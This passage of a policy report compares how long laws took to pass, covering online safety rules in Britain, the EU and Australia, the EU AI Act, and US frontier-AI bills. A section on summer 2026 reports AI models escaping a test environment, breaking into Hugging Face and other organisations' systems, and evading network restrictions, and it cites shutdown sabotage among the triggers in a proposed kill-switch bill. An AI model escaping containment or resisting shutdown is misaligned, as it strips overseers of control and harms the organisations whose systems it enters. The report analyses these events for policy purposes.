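Online safety laws deal with what people see and do on internet platforms, such as illegal posts, bullying and material that encourages self-harm. Britain's law began with a green paper (a consultation document) in October 2017. A White Paper followed in April 2019 and a draft bill in May 2021, which a committee of both Houses examined for five months. Ministers introduced the final bill in March 2022, and it received royal assent on 26 October 2023.

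Britain had four prime ministers between the green paper on internet safety and the Online Safety Act. Disagreement among Conservatives about free speech caused part of the delay, and in November 2022 ministers dropped the duties on material that was legal but harmful to adults. After the Act passed, the communications regulator, Ofcom, had to write detailed codes. It could enforce the duties on illegal content from March 2025 and those protecting children from July 2025.

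The European Union's Digital Services Act passed more easily than the British bill. It sets rules for how platforms handle complaints about illegal content and requires the largest ones to assess the risks their services create, but leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws. It also kept a rule from 2000 that platforms are not liable for illegal material they don't know about. Legislators could therefore avoid much of the argument that had delayed the British bill.

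| | Britain | European Union | Australia (minimum age) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official consultation or inquiry | October 2017 | June 2020 | May 2024 |
| Final bill or proposal | March 2022 | December 2020 | 21 November 2024 |
| From bill to adoption | 19 months | 22 months | 8 days |
| Main duties in force | July 2025 | February 2024 | December 2025 |
| From first official step to main duties | 7 years 9 months | 3 years 8 months | 1 year 7 months |

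### Rules for products already in use

Halting a social media service would take it away from millions of voters, whereas the Asilomar scientists halted experiments in a few laboratories, and European governments stopped approving crops that hardly any farmer was growing. This is Collingridge's problem of entrenchment, and it probably explains why the British and European laws regulate how platforms operate but close none of them. Australia took services away only from children, who can't vote.

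Companies lobbied over biotechnology too, and Harvard hired a lobbyist to fight the Cambridge rules. The platforms have a further advantage because regulators need them to carry out the law. Officials could inspect a laboratory, but only the platforms can check the ages of hundreds of millions of account holders.

The harm from social media is also harder to date than the harm from thalidomide, where doctors could count the injured children and name the drug. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, quoted in Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026), sees a wide gap between public beliefs about social media and mental health and the evidence. Individual deaths have moved politicians. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, killed herself in November 2017 after seeing large amounts of self-harm material, and in 2022 a coroner found that the material had contributed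 to her death. But a single death can't establish how common such harm is, so opponents of a law can acknowledge the tragedy and still dispute the need for legislation.

American courts have acted while Congress has not. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay up to $18 billion and change its products to settle a case that accused it of deliberately building in addictive features. However, many state measures to limit children's access have run into legal obstacles or failed in court, according to Internazionale.

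### Australia's eight-day bill

On 21 November 2024 the Australian government introduced a bill to stop children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. Parliament passed it eight days later, on 29 November. Companies that fail to take "reasonable steps" to keep children out risk fines of up to A$49.5 million.

A parliamentary committee that had studied social media for six months reported three days before the bill appeared. It had heard evidence about age limits but did not recommend one. Its main proposal was a duty of care, which would make platforms responsible for preventing foreseeable harm. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had promised a minimum age in September but settled on 16 only on 7 November, two weeks before the bill appeared. A Senate committee then gave the public one day to comment on the text, received about 15,000 submissions, held a single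 hearing and reported on 26 November.

The six months of inquiry therefore count as deliberation about social media, but only partly about the measure Parliament passed. Supporters could reply that parents had worried about the subject for years and that a poll that month found 77% of Australians in favour. Parliament also saved time by amending an Online Safety Act from 2021 and giving the work to an existing regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, much as Britain had saved time in 2001 by using its existing embryo regulator.

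Much of the decision-making took place in the year after the vote. Ministers first said that YouTube would be exempt, then included it in the ban in July 2025. The government published the results of its trial of age-checking technology nine months after Parliament had passed a law that depended on such technology. The ban took effect on 10 December 2025.

The early results are poor. In a government survey, the share of children aged 10 to 15 with a social media account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share using social media fell only from 85.9% to 81.5% (정 and 신, *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*, 2026). Accounts fell most clearly on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok (Deccan Chronicle, *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media*, 2026). Among parents whose children used social media, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

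Luke Wolfenden of the University of Newcastle and his colleagues followed 408 teenagers and found that over 85% of those under 16 still used a banned platform every week three months after the ban began. Only 66% had faced an age check, and the most common kind asked them to type in their age. This is apparently the British Medical Journal study that Internazionale describes, which found no significant effect on use or time spent.

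iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government compared the ban to minimum drinking ages, which teenagers also break. Louise Holly, a researcher at the University of Geneva, told Internazionale that nobody should have expected habits to change in three months. Both points are fair, though a barman can at least see his customer.

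Poor compliance by the companies may explain more of the Australian law's problems than the eight days parliament took to pass it. In March 2026 the Australian government announced an investigation of five platforms. Parliament would have known more about the weakest part of its plan if it had waited for the trial of age checks. But Britain took almost eight years to introduce its own age checks, and downloads of software that hides a user's location still jumped within days of their start.

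Late in 2026 the Australian House of Representatives passed a bill creating a digital duty of care, two years after the parliamentary committee had recommended one. Around the same time the High Court held its first full hearing in a challenge to the minimum age law by Reddit and a civil liberties group, who argue that it infringes free expression. Even if the minimum age law survives, it can't count as settled before December 2030.

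## The EU AI Act, 2018 to 2028

In June 2018, the European Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on artificial intelligence. The AI Act, which grew out of this work, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its last main duties are due to apply in August 2028.

The Act mostly regulates AI according to its use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Companies that sell AI for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers, must test it, document it and make sure people can oversee it. Most other uses face few rules or none. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission's original proposal did not include this chapter, which legislators negotiated in about a year.

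### The expert group and the consultation

The experts published voluntary ethics guidelines in April 2019. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that industry representatives far outnumbered ethicists and that the group had softened his list of uses that Europe should never allow. That July Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become Commission president, promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days. She took office in December. The Commission published a White Paper within the 100 days, on 19 February 2020, but it only set out options for a law.

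The public could reply until 14 June. According to the European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020), 1,215 people and organisations filled in the online questionnaire, and slightly more than 400 sent position papers. Of those who answered the question on legislation, 42% wanted a new law, 33% thought existing laws might have gaps, and 3% thought existing laws were fully sufficient. Support for a new law was 56% among citizens, 41% among smaller companies, and 11% among large companies. On remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, 55% of citizens wanted a complete ban in public places, compared with 4% of businesses and 4% of public authorities.

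The respondents were self-selected, as in Britain's GM Nation? debate, which drew about thirty times as many responses in one country. Only 449 answered the question on how to define a high-risk use, although most of the law would depend on that definition.

The replies may still have had some effect. The White Paper had divided AI into high-risk and everything else. Academics and civil society groups called this too simple, and the civil society groups also asked for bans on systems that score or manipulate people. The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had several levels of risk and banned some kinds of scoring and manipulation. But the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) acknowledges that the European Parliament had also asked for a law in October 2020 and had attached a draft.

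### General-purpose models enter the draft

The 2021 proposal tied nearly every duty to a system's intended purpose. A company that sold software for ranking job applicants would have to meet the high-risk rules. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so hardly any rule applied to the company that built it. OpenAI had already published one such model, GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, while the consultation was still open.

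Governments noticed the gap within months. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed exempting general-purpose systems from the law unless someone used them for a high-risk purpose, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). A progress report by the Council of the EU shows that 18 governments had sent written comments before Slovenia's proposal.

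In 2022 the Czech chair of the Council instead proposed putting duties on general-purpose systems. Business groups objected in September, in a letter on the website of BSA, a software trade association, that the law should keep to the minimum needed and not hold back the technology. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, gave the main reason for acting early, that AI could change very quickly and the law had to be ready.

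OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and six days later EU governments adopted the Council's position on the Act. The position included an article on general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to decide later which of the high-risk duties those systems should meet. Legislators had been arguing about general-purpose systems for a year by then, although CMS's *General purpose AI models and measures in support of innovation* (2024), a law firm's summary, dates the rethinking to the success of generative AI. That success did make the subject more important.

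ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators in 2023 (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). Members of the European Parliament were still working on their text, partly because their committees had taken until December 2021 to settle which of them would lead. The delay let them respond to ChatGPT by adding an article on "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products, and requiring developers to assess and reduce the risks. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

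### The disputes of late 2023

Parliament, the member state governments and the Commission then negotiated in private. Late in 2023 they still had twelve topics to settle, including foundation models and who would enforce the law, according to a note by the Council of the EU.

In November France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They argued that the danger came from how people used a model, not from the technology. They also wanted European developers, such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, to be able to compete with American ones. Parliament's negotiators replied that a small company building a product on someone else's model could neither inspect the model nor correct its faults, so the model's developer had to be responsible. Parliament's argument seems the better one for hidden faults, though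 it doesn't show which duties are worth their cost.

Under the compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, which outside estimates suggested GPT-4 had exceeded. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, but the duties are binding.

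The other big dispute was over biometric identification. Parliament had voted to ban its live use in public places, but governments wanted the police to be able to use it. Negotiators agreed on a ban with exceptions, such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack, rather than the complete ban the citizens had asked for in 2020.

Negotiators reached the deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it unanimously in May, according to Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*.

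The public could have raised general-purpose models when commenting on the 2021 proposal, but the European Commission did not consult on the rules for these models until the summer of 2024. A Commission notice lists AI developers, companies that build on their models, academics, civil society and copyright holders among those who replied. The law had already passed, so the replies could affect only how officials put it into practice, through the code of practice and a template for summarising training data. Elected members and ministers voted on the rules, but the main argument over them took place among officials, politicians and lobbyists.

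### Duties that apply in stages

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | first bans, and a duty to train staff who use AI |
| 2 August 2025 | duties on developers of new general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | fines for those developers, and duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to label deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children |
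| 2 August 2027 | duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts (originally August 2027) |

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine models itself, restrict access to them in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days before these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

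### The Digital Omnibus

The December 2026, December 2027 and August 2028 dates in the table come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Parliament backed it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied, so companies had to prepare for that deadline without knowing whether it would be postponed.

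The recitals (statement of reasons) of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the postponement to delays in both the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and the national authorities meant to supervise them. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise compliance costs too much. The Act had given governments until August 2025 to name their authorities. Germany had its enforcement law and supervisor by November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

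In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act, and a Commission spokesman ruled one out. The Commission proposed a postponement four and a half months later. Civil society groups criticized it, and more than 120 of them called the wider package of digital amendments the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

The official reason for the delay is believable, since a company can hardly prove that it meets a standard that doesn't exist. But the governments that voted for the delay had caused part of it by appointing their authorities late. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can keep selling the same model afterwards, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The delay therefore gives companies 16 more months to launch recruitment or credit software that may never have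 to meet the rules.

The Omnibus tightened some parts of the Act and loosened others. Legislators added the bans on sexual images and gave the AI Office more power over AI products whose makers also build the underlying model, but they weakened the duty to train staff. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of the standards, with final deadlines in case they never came, but legislators chose fixed dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension.

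Those dates had not changed again by December 2026. The new bans took effect on 2 December, but the Commission published only draft guidelines on how they apply, which were open for comment until 8 January 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). The AI Act can't count as settled law before August 2029, five years after it entered into force. If the five years instead start when most of the high-risk duties apply, which seems fairer, the earliest date is December 2032.

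### How the timetable compares with other EU laws

The alarm date is no later than December 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Most of the Act deals with more ordinary harms, such as biased hiring software, so the expert group's appointment is probably a fairer starting point.

| End point | Date | From December 2014 | From the expert group, June 2018 | From the proposal, April 2021 |
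|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political deal | December 2023 | 9 years | 5 years 6 months | 2 years 8 months |
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 9 years 8 months | 6 years 2 months | 3 years 3 months |
| Full application, as first planned | August 2027 | 12 years 8 months | 9 years 2 months | 6 years 3 months |
| Full application, after the Omnibus | August 2028 | 13 years 8 months | 10 years 2 months | 7 years 3 months |

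The 415 laws that the EU finished between 2019 and 2024 took an average of 20 months from the Commission's proposal to signature, or 24 without laws passed under an urgent procedure, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. Laws agreed at first reading, as the AI Act was, took 17 months on average, or 20 without the urgent ones.

The AI Act took nearly 38 months, almost twice the average for non-urgent laws agreed at first reading. The Digital Services Act took 22 months and the GDPR took 51. The average length of first readings has changed little over two decades. It was 15 months between 2004 and 2009, according to AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, and 18 months in the parliamentary term that ended in 2019, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024).

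These averages cover only laws that passed, including many minor ones. The Commission withdrew 43 proposals in the same five years, and a 2016 proposal on social security was still unfinished when that period ended, after governments had twice rejected a provisional deal. A large, disputed law should take longer than average, so 38 months doesn't show that the EU was unusually slow with AI.

The formal procedure, from proposal to signature, took less than a third of the ten years and two months between the expert group and full application. The Commission took 34 months to go from the expert group to a proposal, and another 50 months will pass between signature and full application in August 2028. The Omnibus went from proposal to signature in under eight months because everyone involved faced the August deadline.

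The rules on general-purpose models moved faster than the rest. Negotiators agreed on them just over a year after ChatGPT's release, and developers had to follow them 20 months later. The Commission could fine developers from August 2026, three years and eight months after the release.

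## Frontier AI and lawmakers in the United States, 2023 to 2026

In December 2026 the United States still had no federal statute on general-purpose models, although Congress had been holding hearings on frontier AI (the most capable such models at a given time) for more than three years. The American rules that carry penalties came from the states, and the federal process was still unfinished.

### The open letter of March 2023

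On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

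The March 2023 letter came too late to be the alarm date under the definition used for the other technologies. Hawking had given his warning on the BBC in December 2014, and in February 2019 the general press reported that OpenAI was holding back GPT-2, an early general-purpose model, for fear of misuse. The letter is better treated as the point when legislators first faced a widely publicised request for a halt. Newspapers around the world covered it, and the Senate held its first prominent hearing on the subject within eight weeks. By December 2026 the federal lag was 12 years from Hawking's warning and 3 years 9 months from the letter.

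No major laboratory stopped. The signatories were mostly asking other people to stop, whereas the scientists behind the Berg letter were giving up their own experiments. The companies they addressed were also competing for customers. Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

### State laws

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them. The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they reported in June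 2025.

Wiener put much of their advice into SB 53, which he had introduced that January as a narrower bill to protect whistleblowers. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's similar RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. They passed the amendments the following spring.

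| Bill | Introduced | Governor's decision | Main duties apply | Introduction to decision | Introduction to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | veto, September 2024 | never | 8 months | none |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | signature, September 2025 | January 2026 | 9 months | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | signature, December 2025 | January 2027 | 9 months | 22 months |

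California took longer than nine months, because the argument began when SB 1047 appeared, about twenty months before Newsom signed SB 53. The law he signed was weaker than SB 1047, which he had vetoed. SB 53 came into force two years and nine months after the open letter, and it can't count as settled before 2031.

Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026, and California passed further AI laws that September. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that disclosure was no longer enough and that a government agency should be able to block dangerous models. By then SB 53 had been in force for five months, and the RAISE Act would not apply for another seven months.

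### Hearings, and attempts to override the states

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most powerful models. Senate leaders held private forums with executives and researchers that autumn, and a bipartisan House task force of 24 members reported in December 2024. None of this led to a statute on frontier models.

President Joe Biden acted sooner, ordering developers in October 2023 to report their safety tests to the government if they were training models above a computing threshold. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, just as presidents had reversed one another's stem cell policies.

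Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a tax bill that would have blocked state AI regulation for ten years. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in an opinion piece, CNA reported in *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

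Later attempts to override state AI rules offered some federal rules in exchange. A June 2026 draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state rules for three years. Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead keep the more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

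Disagreement over whether states may set stricter rules than the federal government has held up a federal privacy law. On frontier AI, some of the people involved moved closer together in November 2026, when Trahan, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and Amodei all said that federal rules should set a minimum that states could exceed. It is much less clear whether enough Republicans will accept that.

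### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also reached four other services. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed one of its own, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

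Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to develop and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. Companies would have to keep the ability to slow or shut down such a system, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that could justify an order, including a system sabotaging a shutdown command and unintended conduct causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Officials would have to match the order to the danger, perhaps starting with a limit on computing power. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

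The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Under its definitions, an incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system that the company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

This gap supports the complaint in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". Thierer, who prefers soft law to statutes, told the magazine that companies would treat a federal standard as enough and stop competing on safety. That is possible, but they would be free to exceed the standard, and the summer's incidents happened without one. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the proposals for leaving unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified.

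The companies acted before Congress did. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August, and stopped training its most capable models in late September after another agent got around its network restrictions. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, and carries no legal penalty.

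### Whether the incidents were a shock

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the Hugging Face hacks and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. According to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, and ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up the ones on oversight.

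Unlike the atomic bomb and thalidomide, AI did not reach the top of the political agenda. Wiblin ranks it fourth or fifth among the causes of the voter backlash in November. The drug amendments of 1962 became law within three months of the thalidomide story, but more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. Kefauver also had an old bill and a willing president. Most of the frontier AI bills were new, and Trump resisted binding rules. The harm was also harder to picture than thalidomide's, because the agents had broken into computers and there were no photographs of injured children.

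The incidents seem to have changed what companies did and what members of Congress proposed, but so far they have not changed federal law. Wiblin guesses that overcoming Trump's opposition would take another event at least as alarming, and urges people to draft good legislation before it comes, which Kefauver's experience supports.

### The autumn proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a procedure for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, though the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described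 it as unlikely to pass.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' press release describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. The first definition is much easier to meet, and an official could plausibly apply it to models already on sale. The pause also has no fixed end, so a slow or underfunded agency would prolong it.

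Sanders had taken a different approach in March, with a bill to halt data centre construction until Congress passed AI safeguards (U.S. Senate (2026)). The moratorium would give the industry a reason to want a statute, as the Kassel ruling did in Germany, but Congress would first have to pass the bill.

Two other proposals rely more on testing. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), which advocates regulation, describes both. Under the proposal from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, government-assigned testers would check models before release or broad use inside the company. Developers would be liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries, and states could set stricter rules. Senator Mark Kelly's framework would have federal agencies and the national laboratories define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they do for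 nuclear materials. Their six-month deadline looks optimistic, because the FDA needed eight years to define a well-controlled drug study.

### What the elections changed

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Wiblin. They would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes and end a filibuster, which he thinks is probably achievable for an AI bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republicans in the House.

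Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, that he expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the threat of a veto as an opportunity to pass lighter rules.

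Congress could also attach AI provisions to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill, much as it renews the Dickey-Wicker amendment through its spending laws. Wiblin suggests using such a bill to fund the government's AI testing centre, whose budget Kornbluh puts at about $10 million a year. Lieu wanted to pass his kill switch bill before the old Congress ended, but it was still in committee in late November.

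### Amodei's outline of 30 November

Amodei had called for slower progress in September. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, he outlined a law for the most advanced developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It has five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
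2. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
4. A company would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement.
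5. An agency would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days that an agency could extend, with an exemption for safety work. He proposed no values for the capability thresholds. He rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the start of training its next model from November to January.

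Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told the progressive news site Common Dreams that the proposed waits would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can yet reliably judge how dangerous a model might become, so approving models one by one would legitimise risky work. If they are right, the objection also applies to Kelly's hazard levels and the Beyer bill's testers, and it favours a rule that doesn't depend on judging each model. The Sanders and Casar ban has a similar problem, since somebody would have to decide which systems are superintelligent.

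Other critics doubted that outsiders could check what Anthropic was doing. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date. The company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the delay was probably real, but the prospectus can't show what the company did with the time. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports much of the outline but worries that companies could game the risk reports, and writes that evaluators have not received the full access they were promised.

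Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with many of the proposals but did not believe Anthropic would fight for them. He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had supported was an industry draft from October that would override some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Anthropic's support for the three state laws is some evidence against his wider claim that its lobbying always favours minimal oversight, although those laws mostly require disclosure. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of his outline as possible one of his top priorities. Bullock suggested that somebody write the bill the essay describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

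## The cases measured on the same scale

The comparison below has 24 rows, one for each country and technology. Twenty of the cases are finished and four, all American, are open. As of December 2026, Congress had not enacted a law on frontier AI, a statute devoted to recombinant DNA research or embryonic stem cell research, or a general privacy law for companies. The lags and medians were calculated for this report, and nobody else has checked them. The sample is small and hand-picked, and the rows are not independent, since five count from the same stem cell announcement and 14 are American or British.

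"By" marks the latest possible alarm date, so a lag counted from it is a minimum. A date given only as a year counts as June of that year, and a season counts as its middle month. A dash means no date or measure is established.

| Case | Alarm | Official deliberation starts | First new binding rule | Statute | Full application | Restraint in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic energy | Aug 1945 | Aug 1944 | Aug 1946 | Aug 1946 | Jan 1947 | Army control |
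| British atomic energy | Aug 1945 | – | Nov 1946 | Nov 1946 | Nov 1946 | – |
| US drug testing | May 1962 | Dec 1959 | Oct 1962 | Oct 1962 | 1962 | 1938 Act |
| British drug testing | Nov 1961 | – | Oct 1968 | Oct 1968 | Sep 1971 | voluntary committee |
| West German drug testing | Nov 1961 | – | 1964 | Aug 1976 | Jan 1978 | registration law |
| US recombinant DNA | Jul 1974 | Feb 1975 | Feb 1977 (Cambridge) | none | – | moratorium, NIH guidelines |
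| British recombinant DNA | Jul 1974 | Aug 1974 | Aug 1978 | Aug 1978 (regulations) | Aug 1978 | voluntary notification |
| British embryo research | by Jul 1978 | Jul 1982 | Nov 1990 | Nov 1990 | Aug 1991 | voluntary licensing |
| Danish genetic engineering | by Jun 1984 | – | summer 1986 | summer 1986 | summer 1986 | – |
| West German genetic engineering | by Jun 1984 | Jun 1984 | Jun 1990 | Jun 1990 | Jul 1990 | funding guidelines |
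| European modified crops | by Jun 1984 | Nov 1986 | Apr 1990 | Apr 1990 | Oct 1991 | national rules |
| British stem cells | Nov 1998 | Jun 1999 | Jan 2001 | Jan 2001 (regulations) | Jan 2001 | 1990 Act |
| German stem cells | Nov 1998 | 2000 | Jun 2002 | Jun 2002 | Jul 2002 | 1990 Act |
| Australian stem cells | Nov 1998 | – | Dec 2002 | Dec 2002 | 2003 | state laws |
| Canadian stem cells | Nov 1998 | Oct 1989 | Mar 2004 | Mar 2004 | licensing never | voluntary moratorium |
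| US stem cells | Nov 1998 | – | none federal | none | – | funding clause |
| Swedish computer records | 1970 | by 1970 | spring 1973 | spring 1973 | Jul 1974 | – |
| US federal records | by 1965 | 1965 | Dec 1974 | Dec 1974 | Sep 1975 | – |
| US company records | by 1965 | 1965 | 2018 (California) | none | – | – |
| British computer records | by 1969 | May 1970 | Jul 1984 | Jul 1984 | Nov 1987 | – |
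| British online safety | by Oct 2017 | Oct 2017 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Jul 2025 | – |
| European online safety | by Oct 2017 | Jun 2020 | Oct 2022 | Oct 2022 | Feb 2024 | liability rule of 2000 |
| European AI | by Dec 2014 | Jun 2018 | Aug 2024 | Aug 2024 | Aug 2028 | ethics guidelines |
| US frontier AI | by Dec 2014 | May 2023 | Sep 2025 (California) | none | – | voluntary accord |

Several countries already had older rules, so the binding-rule column starts with the first rule made after the alarm. Regulations that British ministers made under older Acts count as statutes because they bound everyone in the country. The two online safety rows both use October 2017, when Britain published its green paper, though worries about social media are older. The row for US company records counts only general privacy laws, not narrower ones such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Revisions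 of existing law, such as the GDPR and Australia's minimum age for social media, have no rows of their own.

### Lags and medians

| Case | Alarm to first binding rule | Alarm to statute | Start of inquiry to statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug testing | 5m | 5m | 2y 10m |
| US atomic energy | 1y | 1y | 2y |
| British atomic energy | 1y 3m | 1y 3m | – |
| Danish genetic engineering | 2y 1m | 2y 1m | – |
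| British stem cells | 2y 2m | 2y 2m | 1y 7m |
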